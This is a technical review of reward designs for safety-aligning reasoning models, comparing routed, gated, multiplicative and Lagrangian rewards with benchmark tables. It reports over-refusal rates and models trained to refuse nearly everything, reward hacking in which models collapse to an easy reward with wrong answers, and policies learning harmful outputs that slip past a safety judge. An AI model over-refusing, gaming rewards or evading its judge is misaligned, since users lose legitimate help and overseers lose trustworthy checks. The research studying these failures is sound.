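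| Model | Safe answers (%) | Helpfulness on XSTest (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) | MMLU-Pro accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.80 | 66.45 | 85.44 | 60.98 |
| With SARA | 95.40 | 88.00 | 86.28 | 61.74 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 64.00 | 92.67 | 81.58 | 56.21 |
| With SARA | 95.00 | 93.78 | 81.27 | 56.58 |

Every change in GSM8K accuracy is smaller than one point, even though the training contained no mathematics. This fits the small losses other researchers have found when training for safety with reinforcement learning. It's weak evidence about hard problems, though, because GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems. Zhou and colleagues also compared several versions of the harmful-prompt reward, which shows the effect of scoring the reasoning but doesn't isolate the effect of routing.

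### Adding answer checks and correcting conflicts

*SAVeR²* is closer to how a developer would train a reasoning model. Sun and colleagues used three pools of prompts, each with its own reward. For harmful requests, the reward is the sum of four grades from GPT-4o: for recognizing the danger while reasoning, avoiding harmful content, keeping the answer consistent with the reasoning, and giving safe, useful advice. In the second pool, math answers are checked, code must run correctly, and a model grades answers in other subjects against reference answers. The third pool contains harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and the model is rewarded for judging the request harmless and then answering it well.

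All three pools contribute to the same update, where the safety and reasoning gradients can still conflict. If $g_s$ and $g_r$ are the directions that improve safety and reasoning, *SAVeR²* replaces the safety direction with

$$g_s + \max\!\left(0,\ -\frac{g_s \cdot g_r}{g_r \cdot g_r}\right) g_r$$

When the two directions agree, the inner product $g_s \cdot g_r$ is positive and the formula leaves $g_s$ unchanged. When they conflict, it removes the part of $g_s$ that points against $g_r$. For example, if $g_s = (1, -0.5)$ and $g_r = (0, 1)$, the corrected direction is $(1, 0)$, which still improves safety and no longer lowers reasoning reward.

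Sun and colleagues say that this effectively eliminates the safety tax, but their proof covers only the first-order effect of each step. They bound the remaining effect by a sum that grows with the size and number of the updates. The method also weakens the protection by discarding the reasoning problems that conflict most with the safety gradient before it computes $g_r$. This keeps more of the safety gradient, but the safety update would do the most damage on those problems, and the correction no longer takes them into account.

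The table compares *SAVeR²* with TARS and with GRPO using a single safe-or-unsafe reward, all on distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy is the average over two mathematics tests, two coding tests and the knowledge test MMLU. Safety is the share of safe responses to WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial harmful prompts.

| Training | 1.5B accuracy (%) | 1.5B safety (%) | 7B accuracy (%) | 7B safety (%) | 14B accuracy (%) | 14B safety (%) |
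|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.94 | 56.00 | 65.50 | 53.20 | 73.35 | 56.04 |
| GRPO, one safety reward | 44.21 | 93.20 | 61.75 | 99.20 | 72.49 | 95.20 |
| TARS | 46.04 | 87.60 | 63.49 | 78.00 | 72.58 | 97.60 |
| *SAVeR²* | 47.39 | 98.00 | 64.82 | 98.40 | 73.84 | 100.00 |

*SAVeR²* kept the most accuracy at every size, but at 7 billion parameters its accuracy was still 0.68 points below the original model's. The whole loss came from LiveCodeBench, where the trained model solved ten fewer of the 166 competitive programming problems. Its AIME score did not change, and its scores on the other three tests rose slightly. The 0.49-point gain at 14 billion parameters is no more certain, because one more correct answer on AIME would raise the average by 0.67 points. Routing also looks better than the single safety reward in the TARS rows, but TARS was much less safe at 7 billion parameters,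 so the two methods' accuracy there is not compared at the same level of safety.

The group also trained the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 with this method. On a test that scores both reasoning and answers, the share of safe answers rose from 94.63% to 98.80%, while MMLU accuracy fell from 86.63% to 85.29%.

Two ablations on the 7-billion-parameter model help separate the reasoning data from the gradient correction. StrongReject here includes two jailbroken versions of each request.

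| Training | StrongReject, safe (%) | WildJailbreak, safe (%) | MATH-500 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.16 | 53.20 | 92.80 | 39.76 |
| Without reasoning data | 98.29 | 99.20 | 90.60 | 30.13 |
| With reasoning data, no correction | 98.93 | 97.20 | 90.60 | 32.53 |
| Full *SAVeR²* | 99.57 | 98.40 | 93.06 | 33.73 |

Adding reasoning prompts with their own reward did not improve the MATH-500 score, but it recovered four LiveCodeBench problems. Correcting the safety gradient then added about 2.5 points on MATH-500 and two more programming problems. If these differences are real, including answer-checked problems in the batch isn't enough to protect accuracy. However, the run used only 2,000 training prompts and at most 160 steps, and the task reward might have more effect in a longer run. It is also not entirely clear how the task reward acted, because the paper's main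 formula adds the reasoning gradient to the corrected safety gradient, while its pseudocode updates the model with the corrected safety gradient alone.

### How much of Beacon's improvement comes from routing

The most detailed ablation of routed rewards comes from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*. Their method, Beacon, scores each response for safety $r_s$, utility $r_u$ and honesty $r_o$ with an existing reward model. The reward is

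$$R = F \times \begin{cases} r_s & \text{on harmful prompts} \\ \min\!\left(r_s,\ \dfrac{r_s + r_u + r_o}{3}\right) & \text{on harmless prompts} \end{cases}$$

where $F$ is 1 for a correctly formatted response and 0 otherwise. Suppose a user asks how to kill a computer process. A refusal might score 0.95 for safety, 0.2 for utility and 0.8 for honesty, and a good answer 0.9 on all three. By safety alone, the refusal wins by 0.95 to 0.9. Under the rule for harmless prompts, the answer wins by 0.9 to 0.65.

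Beacon makes three other changes to GRPO:

- On harmful prompts, the update also makes a prewritten safe response more likely, including its reasoning. This gives the model something to learn even when all eight of its own responses are harmful.
- On harmless prompts, an extra KL penalty keeps the model close to its behavior before safety training.
- For every prompt, the algorithm pairs the response with the highest advantage with the one with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. It then drops the quarter of the pairs with the smallest gaps.

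Chen and colleagues trained small adapter layers for 4,500 steps, using prompts and safe responses from Lee and colleagues' *THINKSAFE*. They describe no reward for correct mathematics or code. The harmful-response rates below are averages over HarmBench, StrongReject and WildJailbreak, and over-refusal is measured on XSTest. Accuracy is the average over AIME 2024, GSM8K, MATH500 and GPQA.

| Model | Training | Harmful responses (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Reasoning accuracy (%) |
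|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 29.84 | 0.80 | 74.47 |
| | GRPO | 32.99 | 0.80 | 75.70 |
| | Beacon | 1.85 | 1.20 | 78.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 25.96 | 0.40 | 76.08 |
| | GRPO | 20.03 | 2.00 | 78.07 |
| | Beacon | 2.10 | 1.20 | 80.64 |
| R1-Distill-7B | None | 57.90 | 1.20 | 69.18 |
| | GRPO | 30.78 | 6.40 | 67.53 |
| | Beacon | 21.54 | 0.40 | 70.50 |
| R1-Distill-8B | None | 52.01 | 0.40 | 67.68 |
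| | GRPO | 12.96 | 25.60 | 63.33 |
| | Beacon | 8.22 | 0.40 | 67.94 |

All four models gave fewer harmful responses when trained with Beacon than with plain GRPO, and the two methods differed greatly in over-refusal on R1-Distill-8B. Beacon worked less well on R1-Distill-7B, which still gave harmful responses to about a fifth of the prompts. The safety results don't seem to depend on the judge. For Qwen3-8B, the average of the three harm rates and over-refusal was 1.88% when judged by the safety classifier Llama Guard 3, 2.10% by GPT-6 and 1.94% by human annotators.

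The accuracy gains are more doubtful. On Qwen3-8B, GPQA rose by 10.65 points and GSM8K by 7.51, while AIME rose by 0.58 and MATH500 fell by 0.50. DirectRefusal, which only teaches a model to refuse, raised GPQA on the same model by 8.72 points. The original model also did worse on GSM8K's grade-school problems than on MATH500's competition problems. It may have been losing marks for how it presented its answers, which many kinds of further training could fix.

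The baselines may not be fully comparable either. The figures for the original Qwen3-4B and for DirectRefusal match Lee and colleagues' published results to the second decimal, so Chen and colleagues probably took them from that paper. They say they averaged eight attempts at each of AIME's 30 problems, so every AIME score should be a multiple of 1/240. The baseline scores are, allowing for rounding, but none of Beacon's four are. Small differences in accuracy between Beacon and the other methods are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

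The ablation on Qwen3-8B avoids some of these problems because it compares versions of Beacon with each other.

| Version | Safety error (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Reasoning accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Beacon | 1.88 | 1.20 | 80.64 |
| Without category rewards | 2.04 | 7.80 | 79.96 |
| Without the extra KL penalty | 2.25 | 6.60 | 79.94 |
| Without either of these | 2.36 | 14.40 | 78.89 |
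| Without safe reference responses | 4.68 | 1.60 | 79.45 |
| Without any of the three | 5.16 | 10.20 | 78.26 |

Removing the category rewards raised over-refusal from 1.20% to 7.80%, or from 3 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts to about 20. Removing the KL penalty raised it nearly as much. The category rewards lowered over-refusal by 7.8 points without the penalty and by 6.6 points with it, so the rewards and the penalty seem to work mostly independently. The category rewards account for about half of the reduction from 14.40% to 1.20%.

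Removing the reference responses, by contrast, more than doubled safety error but barely changed over-refusal. Without the category rewards or the KL penalty to counteract them, the reference responses raised over-refusal from 10.20% to 14.40%. So most of Beacon's safety advantage probably comes from imitating safe responses, with routing helping to keep the model from refusing too much. The safety column needs some caution, because it can't be the same four-test average in every row. In the row without category rewards or the KL penalty, over-refusal alone would contribute 3.60 points to such an average, more than the 2.36 reported.

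Category rewards also raised reasoning accuracy by 0.68 points with the KL penalty and by 1.05 without it. Both gains are small given that AIME, which has only 30 problems, makes up a quarter of the average.

A bigger problem for someone choosing a design is that the ablation doesn't compare routing with a weighted sum. Chen and colleagues don't say which reward replaced the category rewards. It was probably the safety score on every prompt, since they present category rewards as a remedy for "a uniform safety objective", and that would give the model no reward for being useful. A more informative ablation would compare Beacon's two rules with a single weighted sum of safety and utility used on every prompt, keeping the reference responses and the KL penalty in both runs.

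### Borderline and mislabeled prompts

Many prompts are hard to label. Kim and colleagues collected 800 of their harmful prompts with an automated search for requests that made the model misbehave. One is a question in mock dialect about how to give "a right nasty piece of work" a good fright without anyone noticing, which could be a threat or a prank. Their harmless prompts include a request for a tutorial on parody accounts of public figures, which would be a request for help with impersonation if it were worded slightly differently.

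The damage from a wrong label depends on the reward behind it, as the formulas of the four methods show.

| Method | Harmful request labeled harmless | Harmless request labeled harmful |
|---|---|---|
| TARS | The preference model decides which response wins | An answer and a refusal can both earn 1 |
| SARA | Full help earns 1, refusal earns 0 | Full reward requires finding harmful intent |
| *SAVeR²* | The model earns reward for calling the request harmless and answering | The model earns reward for finding danger |
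| Beacon | A low safety score caps the reward | Safety score only, plus imitation of a safe response |

SARA is highly vulnerable to misclassified prompts, whether harmful or harmless. If the phishing request is misclassified as harmless, the reward trains the model to write the email. A helpful answer to a question about killing a computer process can receive at most half a point if the question is misclassified as harmful, because the other half requires reasoning that treats the request as malicious.

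Beacon's minimum partly protects against the more dangerous mistake. Suppose the phishing email scores 0.1 for safety, 0.9 for utility and 0.8 for honesty. Its mean is 0.6, but the minimum limits its reward to 0.1, well below the 0.65 that the refusal in the earlier example would earn. Chen and colleagues introduced the minimum to discourage needless refusals, but the mean alone would do that. The minimum adds a safety limit on prompts that are supposed to be harmless. This limit works only if the safety scorer recognizes the harm, and it brings some of the scorer's noise back into the reward for harmless prompts.

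Borderline prompts also undo some of the separation that routing provides. The model never sees the labels, so it has to treat prompts alike if it can't tell them apart. Suppose a share $\rho$ of a group of very similar requests carries the harmful label and the rest carry the harmless one. Averaged over the group, a response earns

$$(1-\rho)\,T + \rho\,S$$

When annotators label similar requests differently, some of those requests get the task reward $T$ and others get the safety reward $S$. On average, the model is trained on a weighted sum of the two, with weights set by how often annotators chose each label rather than by the developer's priorities. If a full answer has $T = 1$ and $S = -1$ and a refusal scores 0 on both, training favors refusing when more than half of the requests are labeled harmful. Changing the labeling instructions could therefore change the model's behavior on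 these requests even if both reward functions stay the same.

Some prompts belong in two categories. A programming task might ask for a script that encrypts every file on a computer and deletes the originals, with tests included. If the developer routes it as a coding problem, working ransomware earns the full task reward, but routing it as a safety prompt means the model gets no credit for legitimate encryption code. A separate category for dangerous-looking code would help only if the developer thought to create it. Developers can instead screen every response for harm, whatever its category, and apply the safety reward only when the screen finds something.

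## Applying the safety reward only when a flag is raised

A gate applies the safety reward only when a classifier raises a flag. Developers can use three kinds of gate. A *prompt gate* classifies the request, so the same rule applies to every response in a group. It works much like the category rewards above, except that a classifier assigns the labels and the task reward can stay on. A *response gate* checks what the model wrote, so the safety reward can apply to the phishing email but not to the other responses in its group. A *threshold gate* withholds one reward until another reaches a set level, for example by giving the task reward only when the safety score is above 0.5.

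When the safety reward depends on a prompt flag, the developer must still decide how to reward responses to flagged prompts. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) gives a safe response to a harmful prompt 1.5. On prompts flagged as merely sensitive, a safe response earns 0.5 and a compliant one earns another 1.0. As written, these rules would give an unsafe answer that complies 1.0 and a safe refusal 0.5. A weighted sum can also reward unsafe compliance more than a safe refusal, though here the problem affects a smaller set of prompts.

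*Don't Walk the Line* (2025) tested an unusual prompt gate for models whose responses pass through a safety filter. On flagged prompts, the reward favored text that looked more unsafe, so that the filter would catch it. On other prompts, it favored safer text. Three of the four models became more harmful, and all four became less helpful. The models refused unsafe requests less often, and the filter missed some of what they wrote instead.

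### Llama 2's rule

Meta combined a prompt gate with a response gate in its Llama 2 chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) gives the reward as

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $R_s$ and $R_h$ are the scores of separate safety and helpfulness reward models. The safety score replaces the helpfulness score, so the two never add up. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below 0.15 were really unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe responses. Much of the work therefore falls to the tags.

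The rule can reward an unsafe response more than a safe one when responses to the same prompt fall on different sides of the threshold. Suppose the phishing request has no tag. The email's safety score of 0.10 is below the threshold, so the email earns that score as its reward. A curt refusal has a safety score of 0.95, which is above the threshold, so it earns its helpfulness score instead, which might be 0.05. The email gets the higher reward even though the rule correctly flagged it. Meta rescaled the scores before training, but its rescaling preserves their order. A tag on the prompt would fix this case because both responses would then earn their safety scores, 0.95 for the refusal and 0.10 for the email.

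### Qwen3Guard's two rewards

The Qwen team's later rule avoids this mistake by pushing flagged responses far down the scale. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of safety classifiers that label text safe, controversial or unsafe, and tests the 4-billion-parameter version as a reward for Qwen3-4B. The simpler of the two rewards uses only the classifier:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the thinking and the final answer are both safe} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

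A controversial verdict counts as not safe. The hybrid reward adds WorldPM, a reward model that scores helpfulness:

$$r = \begin{cases} \min(-10,\ \text{WorldPM}) & \text{if the thinking or the answer is unsafe} \\ \min(-5,\ \text{WorldPM}) & \text{if the answer is a refusal} \\ \text{WorldPM} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Even if WorldPM gives the phishing email +3, the email's final reward is −10. A refusal gets −5. A harmless reply that engages with the user, for example by explaining how banks warn customers about phishing, keeps its full helpfulness score. The harmless reply therefore ranks above the refusal, and the refusal above the phishing email, as long as WorldPM's own scores stay above −5.

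The Qwen team trained only on harmful prompts, using GSPO, a variant of GRPO that clips updates per response. They sampled eight responses to each prompt from Qwen3-4B and dropped any prompt whose responses were all safe or all unsafe, which left 13,700 prompts for the model's thinking mode and 6,700 for its non-thinking mode. They tested the model on 2,000 harmful and 210 benign prompts, and graded it with WildGuard and the much larger Qwen3-235B to avoid relying on the classifier used in training.

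| Mode | Reward | Safe, WildGuard (%) | Safe, Qwen3-235B (%) | Refusals (%) | AIME25 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking | None | 64.7 | 47.5 | 12.9 | 19.1 | 26.4 | 41.7 |
| | Guard-only | 100.0 | 99.7 | 96.6 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 42.0 |
| | Hybrid | 98.1 | 86.5 | 5.3 | 18.2 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| Thinking | None | 59.0 | 43.8 | 6.5 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 55.9 |
| | Guard-only | 100.0 | 99.7 | 95.2 | 66.3 | 46.7 | 53.1 |
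| | Hybrid | 97.4 | 83.4 | 6.2 | 63.5 | 47.5 | 51.2 |

With the guard-only reward, the model became almost perfectly safe by refusing nearly everything. The report doesn't say whether the refusal rate covers all 2,210 test prompts or only the benign ones. Even if the rate covers all of them and the model refused every harmful prompt, the model must have refused at least 64% of the benign prompts in non-thinking mode and 49% in thinking mode.

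With the hybrid reward, the team's training curves, which use Qwen3Guard's own verdicts, show safety rising steadily without the surge in refusals. In thinking mode, the hybrid reward raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of general chat quality, from 13.7% to 16.6%, while the guard-only reward lowered it to 11.7%.

The hybrid model's measured safety depends on the judge. WildGuard rated 2.6% of its thinking-mode responses unsafe, while Qwen3-235B rated 16.6% unsafe. The model's replies to harmful requests are meant to be useful without helping with the harm, and judges' ratings are more likely to differ on such replies than on flat refusals. The formula may also contribute, since it penalizes "unsafe" responses and the report doesn't make clear whether that includes controversial ones.

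The hybrid reward also reduced reasoning accuracy more than the report's summary suggests. In thinking mode, scores fell by 4.7 points on GPQA, 2.1 on AIME25 and 0.9 on LiveCodeBench. The average loss was 2.6 points, compared with 1.3 for the guard-only reward. In non-thinking mode, neither reward changed the average by more than 0.2 points. Neither run had a task reward for mathematics or code, so we can't tell from this experiment whether answer checks would have prevented the loss.

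### Withholding one reward until another is earned

A threshold gate addresses a different problem, the tendency of models to optimize whichever reward is easier to get. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied this in mathematics by training the 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation with one point for a correct answer and a weighted point for staying within 4,000 tokens. In half of the runs, the model received the length reward only when its answer was also correct. The table gives averages over five mathematics tests for GRPO and for the paper's own algorithm, GDPO, which normalizes each reward separately.

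| Length reward | Weight | GRPO accuracy (%) | GRPO over limit (%) | GDPO accuracy (%) | GDPO over limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always available | 1.0 | 68.3 | 0.9 | 68.8 | 0.2 |
| Always available | 0.25 | 68.8 | 2.1 | 69.3 | 1.6 |
| Only if correct | 1.0 | 68.3 | 10.7 | 70.4 | 4.9 |
| Only if correct | 0.25 | 70.6 | 20.2 | 71.2 | 13.8 |

Before training, the model scored 68.0% and went over the limit 54.2% of the time. Without the gate, cutting the weight to a quarter barely changed how often GRPO's model went over the limit, but with the gate, the same cut changed that rate by 9.5 points.

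Liu and colleagues conclude that gating protects the more important reward better than reweighting does. Their GDPO results support this, but their plain GRPO results are less clear, because the ungated run at a weight of 0.25 was slightly more accurate than the gated run at 1.0 and broke the limit a fifth as often. The most accurate runs also wrote the longest answers. They didn't try an ungated weight below 0.25, which might have reached the same accuracy by enforcing the limit less strictly.

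Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, found much worse damage from sums. In their model of training, one way of responding always earns the easy reward, and another aims for the hard reward but sometimes fails. Let $\rho$ be the chance that the second way earns the hard reward when it doesn't earn both, and $\eta$ the chance that either way earns both. If the two rewards count equally and one success is worth a point, the easy way leads by

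$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$$

With $\rho = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.1$ the lead is only 0.09 points, but they prove that average GRPO updates still move the policy entirely to the easy behavior, wherever it starts. One of their models, trained with a reward for answers under 200 tokens, answered a modular arithmetic problem with an incorrect eight-token guess. Lowering the weight on the easy reward delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. When they rewarded brevity only on correct answers, Qwen3-4B solved 58.1% of problems within four attempts, compared with 22.0% when they summed the rewards.

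Refusing is also an easy way to earn a safety reward. The result applies here only to prompts where a response can earn either reward, such as a security-related coding task. The divisor problem is excluded because every response to it is equally safe.

The result also depends on which reward is gated. Suppose the safety reward is 1 for a safe response and 0 for a harmful one. If the task reward is given only when the safety score is above a threshold, the phishing email earns no task reward, and the refusal scores higher at any positive safety weight. If the safety reward is instead given only when the task succeeds, the refusal earns nothing, and the email scores higher at any safety weight because it keeps its task reward.

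Threshold gates can also leave the model with nothing to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends gating rewards for good behavior behind correctness, but warns that the gate almost never opens on a very hard task. It suggests multiplying those rewards by $f\sigma(f)$, where $f$ is the correctness score and $\sigma$ the logistic function, so that partial success earns partial credit. This helps when $f$ can take values between 0 and 1, but with a pass-or-fail check the multiplier is either 0 or 0.73, so it still acts as a hard gate.

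### A gate compared with a sum on safety

Jampani, Mishra and Ekbal compared gating with a weighted sum for safety itself. In *AUDITPLAN* (2026), the model writes a short hidden plan before answering, which labels the request as benign, a jailbreak or an attempt to extract protected information. The baseline reward is a weighted sum of scores for the plan, safety, leakage, helpfulness and format. The gated version adds a further term:

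| Plan | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| Well formed but wrong | −0.5 | 0 |
| Malformed | 0 | 0 |

On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the gated reward lowered the jailbreak success rate from 24.0% to 11.6% and over-refusal from 11.0% to 2.0%. The model is no longer rewarded for refusing a benign prompt, where refusal is the wrong behavior, and it gets the full reward for refusing a jailbreak only if it has labeled the jailbreak correctly.

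This is the closest to a direct test of the two designs, and both measures improved. But the extra term also gives more weight to safety and a correct plan in the total, so a sum with larger weights on those two might have closed part of the gap. The benign test prompts came from ordinary chat, where over-refusal should be easy to avoid, and Jampani and colleagues did not use a mathematics reward. Oddly, when the plan is wrong, the extra term gives an unsafe answer 0 and a safe one −0.5, so only the ungated safety score can make the safe answer score higher overall.

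### What the flag's mistakes teach

Suppose a run draws 10,000 prompts, of which 5% are harmful. A prompt flag catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Benign | 190 | 9,310 | 9,500 |
| Total | 640 | 9,360 | 10,000 |

Of the 640 flagged prompts, 190 (30%) are benign. There are so many benign prompts that even a low false-positive rate produces many false flags.

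A false alarm does little damage if the gate only adds the safety term to the task reward, but it does more if the safety score replaces the task reward, as in Llama 2's rule. Suppose two refusals score 0.95 for safety and two good answers score 0.90. Despite the small gap, GRPO gives the refusals an advantage of +1 and the answers −1, so the model learns to refuse. The 190 prompts will mostly be requests that look dangerous, like the question about killing a computer process, so the model would learn to refuse the kind of prompt that XSTest tests.

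A miss matters when the task reward favours compliance, as a helpfulness model or a set of code tests might. Each missed prompt can then push the model towards harm as strongly as a flagged prompt pushes it away. Flagged prompts outnumber missed ones by nine to one, so the push towards safety is stronger at first. Once the model responds safely to most flagged prompts, though, the responses within most of their groups all earn the same safety reward, and those groups stop contributing to the gradient. If 95% of the 450 flagged groups are uniformly safe, only about 22 still train the model to be safe, while up to 50 missed groups train it to do the opposite. The flagged groups' gradient returns if the harmful behaviour spreads to flagged prompts, but not if it stays within the kind of request the flag misses, such as a disguised one.

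On a harmful prompt with no answer to check, every response has a task reward of 0, so a miss teaches nothing.

A developer can trade missed harmful prompts for false alarms, or the reverse. A more sensitive flag might catch 98% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flag 8% of the rest. It would miss only 10 harmful prompts, but 760 of its 1,250 flags, or 61%, would be false alarms. That trade is probably good if the gate adds the safety term, but bad if it replaces the task reward.

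Real error rates also vary more than this example suggests. When controversial responses count as unsafe, Qwen3Guard's 4-billion-parameter model has an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 92.7 on XSTest's responses but 69.8 on SafeRLHF's. The Qwen team attributes such gaps partly to differences in what the datasets count as unsafe. The refusal flag in the hybrid reward also makes mistakes, and on WildGuardTest about 17% of the responses it flagged were not refusals.

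A response gate is also vulnerable because the policy can change the classifier's input. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Jev, a commercial judge that returns a probability of harm. Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 responses that people had labeled harmful, a kind of mistake that a policy could exploit. It never confidently flagged a benign response.

They then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using another classifier to measure how often the models gave harmful responses that Jev confidently rated as safe. When the reward was one minus Jev's probability of harm, these missed responses became less common in all 11 runs. They usually declined more slowly than the harmful responses Jev detected, so they made up a growing share of the remaining harm. When the reward was instead 1 for a probability below 0.5 and 0 for one above it, the missed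 responses became more common in both runs, which used Llama. This threshold gives a response at 0.49 the same reward as one at 0.01, so the model has no incentive to lower the probability further once it is below 0.5.

A second judge may not help much. People confirmed that ten responses from late in training were harmful, though Jev had confidently passed them. Each language-model judge that Lee and colleagues tried caught at most one of the ten.

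### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI replaced the hard switch with a product. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the reward used for GPT-5 on safety-related prompts:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

Here $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is safety, both from 0 to 1. A response with a severe violation has $s = 0$, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is, while a borderline violation only reduces the reward. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as suggesting a safer alternative or clearly explaining a refusal. The phishing email might score $0.9 \times 0 = 0$, a bare refusal might score $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$, and a refusal that offers to help write a warning to the bank's customers might score $0.6 \times 1 = 0.6$.

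The reward doesn't depend on whether the user meant harm, which helps with requests that could serve good or bad ends. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a question about the current needed to set off a firework charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3, trained to refuse harmful requests, answered in full when the question was phrased like an engineering exercise and refused when it was phrased more bluntly, though the same information would answer both versions.

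Safe-completion training was compared with refusal training on two models built like o4-mini, and GPT-5 Thinking was compared with o3. Human reviewers rated responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior.

| Comparison | Model | Rated safe (%) | Judged more helpful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Refusal training | 87 | 30 |
| | Safe-completion | 90 | 53 |
| Production | o3 | 85 | 32 |
| | GPT-5 Thinking | 90 | 56 |

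The remaining failures also tended to be milder. In the controlled experiment, reviewers gave the lowest safety rating to a third fewer responses from the safe-completion model. On prompts related to biological weapons, an automated grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. However, the safe-completion model in the controlled experiment was slightly less safe on openly malicious requests for illicit help, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly minor.

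The controlled pair is better evidence than the comparison between GPT-5 and o3, which differ in many ways. But the pair differed in supervised examples as well as reward, and its baseline used refusal training rather than a weighted sum or a gate. The evaluation measured safety and helpfulness but not mathematics.

A product also allows some trades of safety for helpfulness. A very helpful answer with a minor violation might score $0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.63$ and beat the fully safe refusal at 0.6. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximizing helpfulness "while strictly adhering to safety-policy constraints", but the formula enforces that strictly only when $s$ is 0. How often the model produces minor violations depends on how the safety scorer grades them, and no term in the reward limits their rate.

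## Setting a harm limit with a Lagrange multiplier

A developer who uses weights, categories or gates learns a model's harm rate only after training it. In a constrained run, the developer first sets a limit on that rate, such as helping with at most 5% of harmful requests.

### From a budget to a penalty

The run has to solve

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[T] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le \varepsilon$$

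where $T$ is the task reward, $C$ the cost and $\varepsilon$ the budget. The average cost should cover only the harmful prompts. If these make up a tenth of the batch and the average covers every prompt, a model that helps with half of all harmful requests still meets a 5% budget.

A gradient step can't enforce a limit directly, so the method moves the limit into the objective, which is then called the Lagrangian:

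$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}[T] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C] - \varepsilon), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The policy is trained to increase $L$, while the multiplier $\lambda$ is adjusted to decrease it. If a policy exceeds the harm budget, raising $\lambda$ lowers $L$ without limit, so that policy can't be the solution. If a policy is under budget, $L$ is smallest at $\lambda = 0$, where only the task reward remains. The policy with the highest $L$ at its least favorable $\lambda$ therefore solves the original problem.

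In practice the algorithm alternates between two updates. It first improves the policy on the reward $T - \lambda C$ with $\lambda$ held fixed. It then measures the batch's average cost $\hat{C}$ and sets

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \alpha(\hat{C} - \varepsilon)\bigr)$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size.

### How the multiplier overshoots

Suppose the policy writes the phishing email 30% of the time, the budget is 5%, $\lambda$ starts at 0, and $\alpha = 1$. At each step, the algorithm measures the harm rate and updates $\lambda$. The policy update then adds the email's penalized reward minus a refusal's, $1 - \lambda$, to the log odds of writing the email. The last column of the table shows the same run with a modified multiplier.

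| Step | $\lambda$ | Harm (%) | Harm, modified multiplier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 56 | 18 |
| 4 | 1.64 | 35 | 13 |
| 7 | 2.09 | 2 | 9 |
| 20 | 1.48 | 0 | 5 |
| 49 | 0.03 | 0 | 5 |
| 54 | 0.08 | 27 | 5 |

At first $\lambda$ is too small, and the task reward pushes harm up to 56%. By the time harm falls below the budget, $\lambda$ is about 2, twice the value at which the email and the refusal tie. It then falls slowly, because one step can raise it by as much as 0.95 but lower it by at most 0.05. The policy refuses almost every time for more than 40 steps, until $\lambda$ nears 0 and harm returns. A higher starting value would avoid the early rise in harm, but *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) warns that a multiplier that starts too high slows learning.

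Harm averages 4.8% over steps 0 to 52, which is within the 5% limit, but hardly any checkpoint is close to 5%. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) object in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the Lagrangian method guarantees the limit only on average over training, while a developer has to deploy one model. Developers should therefore measure harm on the checkpoint they will release.

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) attributes the overshoot to how the multiplier is updated. The multiplier is a running sum of past excesses (integral control), so it keeps growing until the excess is gone. The paper adds one term proportional to the current excess and another that depends on how fast the cost is changing. The modified run in the table adds only the proportional term, set to five times the current excess. Harm then falls steadily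 to the budget and stays within half a point of it.

The gain is less reliable outside a toy example. Stooke and colleagues reported better results on Safety Gym, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning. But *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between Stooke's method and ordinary multiplier updates on simulated control tasks, even after considerable tuning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) that both kinds of update still oscillate and often break the limit. They propose another controller and report that it cuts violations by up to 74%.

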